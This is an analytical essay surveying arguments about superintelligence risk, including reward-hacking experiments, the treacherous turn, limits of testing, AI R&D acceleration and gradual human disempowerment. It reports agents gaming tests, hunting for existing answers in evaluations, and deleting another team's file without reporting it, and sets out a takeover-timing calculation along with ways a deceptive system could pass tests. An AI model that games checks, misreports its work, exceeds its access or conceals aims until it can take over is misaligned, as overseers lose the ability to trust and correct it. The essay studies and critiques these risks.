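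### Understanding what people meant

Another objection is that a superintelligence would know what its designers meant. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), denied that ethical behaviour was especially difficult to build into one. A participant in the reading group proposed a machine that has to make ten paperclips without killing people or otherwise disrupting the world. If it can understand "make ten paperclips", it can presumably understand those conditions too.

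Language models have made this objection stronger. A current chatbot asked how to make people smile will suggest jokes and kindness, and it can explain why facial paralysis would not count. Bostrom's answer in the book was that the machine may fully understand what the programmers meant, but its goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant. That is correct for a machine whose programmers wrote its goal as a formula. The argument shows that a machine can understand what its programmers meant without acting on it, but it does not show that a machine that understands will fail to act on it.

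Developers now train a model on huge amounts of text and then reinforce the responses that score well with human judges or automatic tests, instead of writing the goal as a formula. Users can give instructions in ordinary language, and nobody has to write down everything people value. Arbital describes learned goals as only part of a solution, because a large, complicated goal may also be maximized by an unexpected outcome. A trained model may have many habits that work well together rather than a single goal. The third premise would then apply less directly, since such a model would have no obvious use for unlimited resources.

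But training still needs a score, and Goodhart's law applies to scores. Gui (2026) explains in *Coding or Cheating?* that the reward only partly specifies the real objective. Training therefore reinforces whatever earns the reward, whether or not the developers wanted it.

### Reward hacking in 2025 and 2026

Reward hacking means earning a high score without completing the intended task. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) treat it as a form of misalignment, in which a system technically follows its instructions but violates their intent. They say early examples already occur. Experiments in 2026 measured how often AI agents hack their rewards.

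*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, ranging from a small program for reading data files to an entire operating-system kernel. The agents could see one set of tests, which checked each feature separately. A hidden set checked whether the features worked together, as real users would need them to. All the leading agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones. The gap was larger for smaller models, which counts against the idea that reward hacking always gets worse as models improve. Some of the gap may also be due to lack of skill, since combining features is harder than building them one at a time.

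Gui looked for more deliberate shortcuts. The experiment used 20 difficult tasks from three large open-source software projects, including Linux, and ran each model three times on each task. Gui removed the known solutions and blocked internet access, but nearly every model still searched for an existing answer, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. Some searched far outside the project's files, and some carried on after recognising that they were in a test. Gui chose tasks hard enough to provoke this behaviour, so the results don't measure how common it is in everyday work.

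Cheating can also spread between agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, many of which could see their teammates' work.

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| First round, with no earlier work to see | 33% |
| After seeing a cheat that had been accepted | 94% |
| After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat | 34% |
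| New problem, after earlier seeing an accepted cheat | 70% |
| New problem, after earlier seeing no work | 32% |
| Network of 256 agents, next to a cheat | 44% |
| Network of 256 agents, not next to a cheat | 2% |

In the first-round experiment, Vaid told the agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. Some may have taken this as permission to cheat, so the 33% figure is hard to interpret. The comparisons between groups are more informative because they show that merely seeing a cheat changed what the agents did. This change required no retraining, unlike emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave more widely.

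Developers can evidently reduce the problem. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports results from the safety company Gray Swan, which tested models in 25 scenarios across 11 environments, running each variant five times. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of cases and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in 0.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting it. This is perverse instantiation on a small scale, since the agent did free up the space.

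These experiments are good evidence for the part of the argument about faulty goals. Capable systems do satisfy measures in ways their users would reject, and the ability to understand instructions does not reliably prevent this. The experiments are much weaker evidence for instrumental convergence, because the agents were taking shortcuts to finish a task, not gathering resources or trying to survive.

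A low rate of cheating in tests is also less reassuring for a more powerful system. An agent that cheated 0.8% of the time would do so about 8,000 times in a million similar tasks. People can restore a deleted file or rewrite a bad program, but they could not correct even one such error by a machine that nobody could stop.

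## Whether a superintelligence's failure can be predicted or tested for

Anyone who builds a machine that nobody could stop needs to find out beforehand whether it will fail, either by predicting its behaviour or by testing it. The researchers who most fear superintelligence confidently predict that it would kill everyone, but they also say that nobody can foresee what it would do, which seems to rule out prediction. It is puzzling how they could foresee the result without foreseeing the steps that lead to it.

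### Predicting the winner but not the moves

A novice can predict that a grandmaster will beat an amateur without being able to predict any of the moves. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines watching Garry Kasparov play a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves, and for either one he can only guess the move that looks best to him. He still expects Kasparov to win, and a Kasparov loss would count against that belief.

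He also describes a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He cannot predict any of the turns, but he can predict the destination because he knows that his friend wants to get him there, plans well and knows the roads. One commenter compares this to a thermostat set to 20°C. Nobody can say when the heating will come on, since that depends on the weather and the number of people in the room, but anyone can predict the temperature.

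As a player gets better, we become less sure of its next move and more sure that it will win. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* names this state of mind after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Vinge once proposed a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence, and his editor replied that neither he nor anyone else could write it.

Arbital shows with a thought experiment that these beliefs are consistent. Suppose the chess computer Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, and you give each a probability of 5%. Another program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with the probabilities you gave. You would predict both programs' next moves with the same probabilities, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A surprising move from Deep Blue is probably a good move you missed, whereas one from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. Your belief that Deep Blue plays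 well therefore contains information that your forecasts of its individual moves leave out.

### Yampolskiy's proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy offers a proof that the steps really are unforeseeable. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues that nobody can precisely and consistently predict a superintelligence's specific actions, even if they know its final goal. The proof works by contradiction:

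1. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person could make the same decisions.
3. So the person would be as intelligent as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person.
5. So no person can accurately predict its decisions.

The proof covers only predictions that people make without a machine's help. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* includes this restriction because someone with a copy of the program could run it and read off its decisions. This may not help much, since running a superintelligence to see what it does could be as dangerous as putting it to work. The proof also doesn't rule out predicting some individual decisions. A weak chess player can often tell that a grandmaster is about to recapture a queen. In noughts and crosses, where people already know the best play, even a superintelligence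 would have no surprising way to win.

Yampolskiy accepts that people could still predict a superintelligence's behaviour better than chance, and perhaps its results. He quotes Bostrom, who expects that a superintelligence would spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and that its values would determine what it built there. He also quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who thinks the laws of physics let us rule out some futures.

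An unpredictable system is dangerous only if some of the things it might do are dangerous. Nobody can predict the moves of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, but it is harmless because it can only choose legal chess moves. Yampolskiy's proof of unpredictability therefore doesn't establish his conclusion that completely safe AI is impossible.

### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect the worst

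Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who works with him at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the best-known case for predicting a catastrophe in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its central argument is roughly this:

1. Developers do not write a modern AI's goals. They adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well, without understanding what the numbers do.
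2. A system trained this way will probably end up wanting things its developers did not intend.
3. Hardly any of those goals would be best served by a world with humans living freely in it.
4. A superintelligence could get what it wanted even if humanity resisted.
5. So if anyone builds one with anything like present methods, everyone will die.

An example from chess supports the fourth step. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, in the book's online supplement, argues that it is impossible only in some respects. A person playing Stockfish can't predict its moves but can easily predict that it will win. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise expect that as an AI acting in the real world becomes more intelligent, its actions will be harder to predict but it will be more likely to reach its goal.

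We can't infer from this what the goal will be. A passenger who doesn't know where the driver wants to go can't predict the destination, however good the driver is. Yudkowsky and Soares can predict the outcome without knowing the goal only because they think nearly every goal would be fatal. That depends on the second and third steps, which are claims about training and about how useful resources are for most goals. Arbital defends the third step with an imaginary alien machine. If we found one with superconducting cables, we could infer that it moved electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for. Similarly, we might predict that a superintelligence would want energy before we knew why. This is reasonable for systems with ambitious goals, but it doesn't show that training will produce such systems.

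### How far the chess analogy goes

Chess players have a long record of games from which to work out the odds. Under the standard Elo rating system, a player rated D points below an opponent can expect an average score per game of

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A gap of 800 points gives the weaker player about one point in 100 games, and a gap of 2,400 gives one in a million. Nobody can calculate the odds of a contest between humanity and a superintelligence this way, because there have been no such contests. As a commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* observes, we can predict Kasparov's victory because his track record shows that he beats ordinary masters.

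Chess players start with equal forces, but a grandmaster who gives up enough pieces will lose to a beginner, so the result depends on resources as well as skill. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* draws this kind of lesson from AlphaZero, a program that learned to decisively beat the chess engine Stockfish in under 24 hours of training. Its author would bet on AlphaZero against all the world's grandmasters together, but insists that superintelligence is not omnipotence. Humans would begin with the armies, factories and power stations, though they could lose that advantage without a fight if they had already put AI systems in charge of them.

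In some situations, extra intelligence hardly helps. AI Impacts, a research group, gives the example of a pinball machine in which uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, so an error the size of an atom grows to the size of the disks the ball bounces off. No intelligence could predict the ball's path beyond that point, but a good player with flippers can react to each bounce instead. A superintelligence could deal with unpredictable events in the same way if it had time to observe and respond. The limit is more serious for a plan that has to work without corrections.

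A superintelligence's flaws would not necessarily protect us from it. *Generalisation isn't actually that important* describes drawn positions that chess engines evaluate as won. The engines still beat every human, because such positions rarely decide a game. Chess also has a fixed set of legal moves, whereas a superintelligence in the real world could do things that nobody had thought of.

Sceptics understandably ask for a detailed account of how a superintelligence would defeat us. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, explains why this is an awkward test. If people can already describe a route to disaster in detail, discovering it doesn't take superhuman intelligence. A convincing account would probably also lead people to block that route, and anyone who had found one would be reluctant to publish it. The lack of a detailed account is therefore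 weak evidence of safety. It isn't evidence of danger either, because nobody could give such an account if the catastrophe were impossible.

### Why good behaviour in tests may not last

Developers who cannot predict a system's behaviour can still observe it in tests, but a system in a test has fewer options than one with real power. *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reproduces a passage from the book's online material in which Yudkowsky and Soares imagine making a co-worker named Bob dictator of a country. To test whether he would abuse the position, his colleagues first make him mock dictator of a town. Bob behaves well, but the townspeople are watching and could still beat him up, and he has never had the option of ordering an army to intimidate parliament.

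Bob might honestly intend to behave well and then change when he gets the army. A machine's behaviour could change for a similar reason. In one of Bostrom's examples, a machine helps its sponsor until it is able to put electrodes in his brain. But Bob might also have planned to seize power all along. Bostrom calls the AI version of this danger the treacherous turn. A system with the wrong goal understands that its developers would switch it off or retrain it if they knew about that goal, so it cooperates while it is weak. Once it is strong enough to succeed, it stops cooperating without warning.

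In Bostrom's illustration, early driverless vehicles and military drones cause accidents through poor judgement. Smarter systems cause fewer, and the public learns that more intelligent AI is safer. This holds for years, until a system becomes intelligent enough to see that its best strategy is to pretend to be safe. Bostrom therefore expects AI systems to become more obedient as they improve, up to the treacherous turn. Someone who thinks the systems are becoming safe expects the same, so growing obedience is weak evidence for either view.

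How long a system would wait depends on what it expects to happen if it does. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 1 by the standard of its goal, a failed attempt is worth 0, and continuing to cooperate is worth w. If p is its chance of success, it should attempt a takeover when

p > w

A system under little pressure to act soon might have a w of 0.9, and would do nothing until it was 90% sure of winning. A system that expected its developers to replace it within months might have a w of 0.05. It would act on a 6% chance and almost certainly fail, which would give people a warning. One participant in the discussion of the *Non-review* grants that an AI might make such an early attempt if it expected more powerful AIs to come later. Another suggests that AI systems might be perfectly allied, so that none would mind if a successor took over instead. In that case, even a system facing replacement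 would have a reason to wait.

The value of testing depends on how well a dangerous system can hide. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a new system is dangerous, and a safe system always passes their tests. The table shows the remaining chance of danger after the system passes several tests in a row, assuming that each test is an independent chance to expose a dangerous system.

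| Chance that a dangerous system passes each test | After 10 passes | After 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.7% | 0.06% |
| 99% | 9.1% | 6.3% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

Running many tests is far better than running a few if dangerous systems sometimes slip up, but more tests of the same kind are useless if a system can recognise every one. Developers could try to make a test indistinguishable from a real opportunity to take over, or examine the system's internal workings for signs of deception. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that both methods need a theory of how the system thinks, which nobody can fully check until the system has a real opportunity to take over. Its thinking may also change as it becomes more intelligent. This is a good reason not to treat either method as proof of safety, but both could still expose many systems that are bad at hiding their intentions.

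### Only one try

If a test fails to expose a dangerous system, people may not be able to recover from its first serious failure. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* compares the problem to a space probe, which engineers cannot retrieve for repairs. NASA had designed the Viking 1 lander to accept new software by radio. In November 1982, engineers sent an update to protect its ageing battery and accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, so the lander could no longer receive a correction. An AI system that people can retrain or switch off has a similar weakness if a fault makes it unwilling to let them.

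NASA tested the Mars Observer, an $813 million probe, on Earth but still lost it in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Small amounts of fuel and oxidiser vapour most likely leaked through a valve during 11 months in space and exploded when the engine restarted. The engineers knew the relevant physics and had experience of earlier probes, but nobody had reproduced the conditions of those 11 months in a test.

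These comparisons show that one-try projects are hard, but they can succeed. Viking 1 had landed safely on NASA's first attempt and worked for six years. But NASA understood its spacecraft much better than developers understand the systems they train, and it could have recovered from losing one.

Paul Christiano, an American AI safety researcher, accepts that there may be a critical try that people have to get right. A comment on *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* quotes his complaint that Yudkowsky often moves from this to the claim that nobody can learn anything useful beforehand. Christiano expects researchers to learn a lot by trial and error. The essay accepts that NASA learned a good deal from earlier probes, and denies only that this made the final attempt repeatable. In its example, a shoe company can redesign a shoe many times but may get only one chance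 to survive as a business. Christiano and Yudkowsky therefore disagree mainly about how well lessons from weaker systems would apply to a system that could take control.

### Whether warnings would come first

Gradualists answer that Bob would never go straight from running a mock town to running a country. In the *Non-review* discussion, one participant describes a long series of Bobs who start as interns, then manage teams, then run a real town and a province. To keep their intentions hidden, all of these Bobs would have to succeed at deception every time while still failing at other tasks. The participant finds this very unlikely and expects a series of growing failures first, so that people would have had "many shots and missed them all" before any catastrophe.

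Another participant answers that nobody can learn from such failures whether the final safeguard works. Suppose developers catch a system scheming, retrain it, and see no more scheming. The retraining may have stopped the scheming, or it may have taught the system to avoid being caught. Critics also worry that companies will correct each visible fault and treat the falling number of incidents as progress. That danger is real, but it comes from how people respond to warnings, so it gives no reason to think that there would be no warnings.

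A longer period with AI systems around the human level would give people more time to respond and to use those systems for safety research. One commenter on *The Problem*, an essay presenting MIRI's position, gives a personal estimate that three years of such systems before obvious superintelligence would make an AI takeover about three times less likely.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, distinguish between inventing a more capable AI system and putting it to consequential use, which they expect to happen slowly. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. They argue that hospitals, banks and governments will not hand over important decisions until a system has proved reliable in less important ones, so a machine that took instructions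 absurdly literally would fail long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

They regard deceptive systems as an engineering problem that developers can address before and after release. They also deny that people must match an AI's intelligence to control it. A company can limit a system's access, monitor it, and install automatic cut-offs, much as it does with other machines and with its own staff. These measures don't require anyone to predict the system's next action. The measures are most convincing against accidents and ordinary misbehaviour, and less so against a system that has behaved well for years to gain access.

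### Whether progress could outrun the warnings

Warnings would be of little use if AI systems improved themselves so fast that nobody had time to act. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that this will happen. He argues that such an extraordinary claim needs very strong evidence, and that several things tend to slow growth. One is that good ideas become harder to find. For example, doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. A process also moves only as fast as its slowest essential part, so the need for experiments or new hardware may delay improvements in software. And steady gains in performance, such as at chess, have often required exponential growth in computing power.

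To illustrate the dispute, suppose each step in AI capability doubles the speed of research but makes the next step harder, and the first step takes 12 months.

| How much harder each step is than the last | Months for steps 1 to 4 | Total time for all later steps |
|---|---|---|
| No harder | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | 1.5 months |
| Twice as hard | 12, 12, 12, 12 | No limit |
| Three times as hard | 12, 18, 27, 40.5 | No limit |

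Progress explodes in the first row and slows down in the last, though AI accelerates research equally in both. Even in the first row, physical limits would eventually end the explosion. Thorstad's argument is about which row is closest to reality, and evidence that AI helps researchers doesn't show which one is.

The best recent evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI systems, which had about 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's finding that the company had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before October 2025. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica,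 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Lorica reports that estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. The evidence mostly concerns tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a speed-up on three of four measures of AI progress. But two straight trend lines fitted those measures best, which suggests that progress sped up once, apparently because of models trained to reason at length, rather than accelerating continuously.

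METR's estimate is evidence against the view that bottlenecks would have cancelled out AI's help by now. It does not refute Thorstad, because progress could double in speed and still slow down later. It also does not directly contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, since it measures how fast one company's models improve, not how fast society adopts them. But it does reveal a gap in their reassurance, because an AI company can use a new model in its own research without waiting for hospitals or regulators. A dangerous system might therefore gain influence there before it had a long public record.

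The estimate also bears on whether people notice warnings in time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. In August, Anthropic published a report on the risks of automating AI research. METR (2026), in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. People who had studied the company's data thus disagreed about whether it contained a warning sign. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the abilities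 most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure, so such disagreements may become more common.

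## Slow failures with no decisive event

People could lose control of their future without any AI system seizing it. Grey and Segerie call such risks systemic because they come from how AI fits into economies and governments. A test for deception or sabotage would not detect them, since every system might be doing what its users asked.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe. A decisive risk involves an abrupt, large-scale event that causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline, such as a superintelligence turning everything into paperclips. An accumulative risk comes from many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an unrecoverable collapse. Most writers have had the decisive kind in mind. Ord, for example, wrote that a true existential catastrophe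 must be "the decisive moment of human history".

Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into wars. A world not already weakened by these earlier problems might have restored the power and recovered.

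The mechanism depends on whether damage outpaces repair. Suppose a society starts with 100 units of resilience, meaning that it can recover from any shock smaller than 100. Disruptions caused by AI remove 6 units a year, and repairs such as new laws and better security restore r units. After t years its resilience is

100 − (6 − r)t

The table shows when a shock of 40 becomes too large to recover from.

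| Units repaired per year | A shock of 40 is too large after |
|---|---|
| 2 | 15 years |
| 4 | 30 years |
| 5 | 60 years |
| 6 | Never |

The shock is the same size in every row, so investigators who looked only at the blackout would miss most of the cause. Kasirzadeh also expects damage to make repair harder. For instance, if governments increase surveillance, citizens resist and governments respond with more, which weakens the democratic institutions that might have fixed the problem.

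One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can travel, but it is poor evidence that societies could not recover from one. The scenario makes a severe collapse easier to imagine but gives little reason to think it would be permanent.

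### Gradual disempowerment

Kasirzadeh's story still ends in a crash. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence permanently without one. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People influence them partly through deliberate acts such as voting, and partly because these systems cannot work without human labour and thought.
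3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, people lose much of their influence.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect each other, so a loss of influence over one speeds up the loss of influence over the rest.
6. People could therefore end up unable to command resources or affect what happens, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

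Companies now have to hire people and sell to them. Wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60% of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI did most of the work, people would earn less in wages, and companies would increasingly produce for whoever else had money.

States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues think this need helped bring about public education and wider political rights. They compare a future state funded by taxes from AI companies to today's rentier states, which are funded largely by income from resources such as oil and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse an order to fire on a crowd, which a government with automated forces would not have to worry about.

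Ideas have needed human minds to spread, so an ideology that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write, recommend and read most of what circulates, a harmful idea could survive without a healthy human community. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody and occasionally hostile persona called Sydney. People posted the conversations online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in another company's model.

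The fifth step explains why obvious remedies may backfire. A government could tax AI companies and give the money to people who had lost their jobs. That would solve the economic problem but leave people dependent on a state that no longer needed them.

None of this requires a hostile machine. Companies adopt AI because their competitors do, and states adopt it because their rivals do.

Like the hobbyists in an economy of uploads, people could keep getting richer while their share of all income shrank to almost nothing. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, and consider it an enormous loss of potential even if nobody's life gets worse. In absolute disempowerment, by contrast, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many cannot meet their basic needs. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes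 the same path from lost jobs to unaffordable necessities, and concludes that much of the protection would have to come from managing how society adopts AI and ensuring people's needs are met.

People plainly have influence because others need their work, so the early steps are well supported. The last step is the weakest, because people could lose much of their influence without losing all of it, and a small share of a vast economy could still feed everyone if people managed to keep it.

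### A world run on measurable proxies

Christiano (2019) sketched an earlier version of this argument in *What failure looks like*. In the first part, machine learning makes people much better at getting what they can measure, which is often only a proxy for what they want. In Christiano's examples, the police might reduce reported crime without preventing crime, and an investor might grow richer on paper without gaining real control over resources. This is Goodhart's law applied to a whole society. For a while people notice the gaps and choose better measures, but eventually the world becomes too complicated for them to see what is going wrong. In the second part, training accidentally produces systems that seek influence, and these end up in conflict with humans.

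*Some thoughts on risks from narrow non agentic AI* questions whether the pressure to pursue measurable goals is so strong. GDP is easy to measure, yet politicians ignore most of what economists recommend for raising it. But politicians pay close attention to votes, which are also easy to count, so the measures most likely to dominate decisions are the ones that determine who keeps their job.

Christiano said in the discussion of his post that he was describing what would happen if researchers failed to build AI that tries to do what people want. He thought they would probably succeed well enough to avoid catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues' argument applies even if they succeed, because a perfectly obedient system can still replace the human labour that gave people influence.

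### When delegation cannot be undone

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people can hand decisions to a machine and keep meaningful influence without supervising every action, as long as they can challenge decisions, replace the system and change the rules it works under. Disempowerment is permanent only if no realistic way of doing any of these things remains. They add that formal authority may outlast real influence, so people may have a legal right to switch a system off without being able to do so.

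Suppose a hospital lets an AI system choose its patients' treatments. In the first year, its doctors could take over again within a day. Thirty years later, it may have no doctors who have ever chosen a treatment. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop learning skills as soon as they think machines will take over the work, which may be well before the machines can do it. The hospital could still train new doctors, but that would take years and require someone who still knew how to teach them.

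Other people may also block a reversal. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, imagines a bloc of "AI loyalists" whose jobs and investments depend on the technology and who defend its expansion. Reversal would then be a political struggle, which the loyalists might win.

On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano described a harder case, in which AI systems together become much more powerful than humans and do nearly all the work. People would then have no alternative to them, and the systems could prevent any attempt to go back, making delegation strictly irreversible. But this assumes that the systems would resist, and Kulveit and colleagues do not need that assumption until the final stage of their argument, if at all.

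Such a world could end in lock-in. Ordinary technologies become locked in because changing them is expensive. Jedlička's example is the British Gauge Act of 1846, which settled a dispute between railway companies over track width. A determined enough country can still pay to replace its railways, but an existential lock-in would be impossible to undo.

Grey and Segerie worry about a lock-in of values, in which AI freezes today's moral and political views before people have had time to improve them. If something similar had happened in 1700, slavery might still be legal almost everywhere. In the discussion of Christiano's post, Wei Dai suggests how this could happen without anyone wanting it. AI systems with fixed goals may find it easier to merge or cooperate, and fixed goals also protect against manipulation, so competition could favour systems whose values nobody can change. Gradual disempowerment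 could also lead to the opposite outcome, a culture that machines keep changing and people can no longer influence.

### Responsibility in teams of AI agents

Many of these arguments assume that well-behaved parts can add up to a badly behaved whole. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on a small scale by comparing single AI agents with teams built from the same model. In the main experiments, each team had a manager that divided up the work and eight coders that could not message each other.

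In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but it could not do both. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, so even treating only the 27 needed to reach 95% would have cost $1,445 per patient. The task tested which goal the agents would sacrifice. In a second task, they had to recommend news articles, and the most popular articles were mostly misinformation.

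The table shows how far the teams' average safety scores fell below those of a single agent. The score is the percentage of sepsis cases caught, or the percentage of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

| Claude model | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (the most capable) | 59 points lower | 3 points lower |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 points lower | 12 to 17 points lower |
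| Opus 4.6 | 35 points lower | 12 to 17 points lower |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 point lower | 12 to 17 points lower |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 points lower | 12 to 17 points lower |

Better models therefore did not reliably make safer teams. The researchers also had agents write consulting proposals, where the gap was clear for Opus 4.1 but smaller for most other models. A small gap on one task did not guarantee a small gap on the other.

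Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to discover that it would harm patients, and, if they discovered this, to try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, but they explained much less in the news task. The evidence for these behaviours comes from another AI model, which read the transcripts with information about how each run had ended. That information may have influenced its findings.

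Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they had instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a document setting out the safety requirements and to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any part of it. This brought the teams' sepsis scores back to the level of single agents, though Opus 4.6 teams remained 8 points behind on the news task.

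The study is good evidence that agents can behave well alone and worse together without any of them being hostile. However, all the models came from one company, and better instructions could largely correct the failure, which makes it much less serious than a permanent loss of control. But the remedy worked because the manager could put someone in charge of the whole program, which nobody can do for the world economy.

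### Owners and voters

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose power if AI did all the work, even though they would still own the companies and elect the governments. They note that ownership has not always preserved power, citing Beren Millidge's example of England's landed aristocrats, who began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. This example supports the prediction of relative disempowerment better than that of absolute disempowerment, since a family can lose political influence without losing its home.

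Votes could also come to matter much less. Politicians might rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, to write those laws, and to explain what existing laws mean. Elections would continue, but electing different politicians would have little effect.

Still, people do not lose all political influence when they stop working. Pensioners are a powerful voting group in many democracies. Norway has earned a great deal from oil since the 1970s and has remained a democracy, probably because it already had strong institutions when the money arrived. Legal control therefore protects people as long as courts enforce it and officials obey the courts. It protects them less if AI systems also run the courts and the police, because owners and voters would then depend on those systems to uphold their rights.

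### Advice from aligned AI

AI that shared people's aims could warn them that they were losing influence and help them regain it. Carl Shulman made a version of this point in reply to Christiano. He expects people with fairly well-aligned AI to build better-aligned AI immediately and reverse most of the early harms, such as social media feeds that maximise clicks. If people have already lost the power to reverse the harms, he expects them to lose nearly all control. On this view, a long period of partial disempowerment is unlikely.

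Good advice is not always enough, however. Suppose that each of 100 companies can gain 5 units of profit by replacing its staff, but that the wages lost each time a company does so cost the 100 companies a total of 10 units in sales, spread equally among them. Each company loses only 0.1 from its own decision, so it gains 4.9 by replacing its staff, whatever the others do. If they all do it, each one gains 5 and loses 10. An honest adviser could explain this to every company and would still have to tell each one that replacing its staff would increase its profit.

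The companies need an agreement they can enforce. AI might help with that too, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates that represent people's interests and better tools for bargaining. Aligned AI is therefore a much stronger answer if people use it to coordinate than if each company or government uses it only to compete. Srinivasan and colleagues' results also raise a doubt, because an agent that would report a problem when working alone may ignore the same problem when it falls outside its part of the job.

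### Time to react

Gradual harm ought to give people time to resist. Jedlička complains that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues describe harms that reinforce each other but say little about what would slow them down. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. Film and television writers have gone on strike to demand rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may help them organise. Jedlička also expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a uniform worldwide loss of control less likely.

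This is a serious gap in the scenarios. In the resilience table, enough resistance would raise repairs to 6 units a year and prevent the collapse. But Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and a country that restricts AI may fall behind one that does not.

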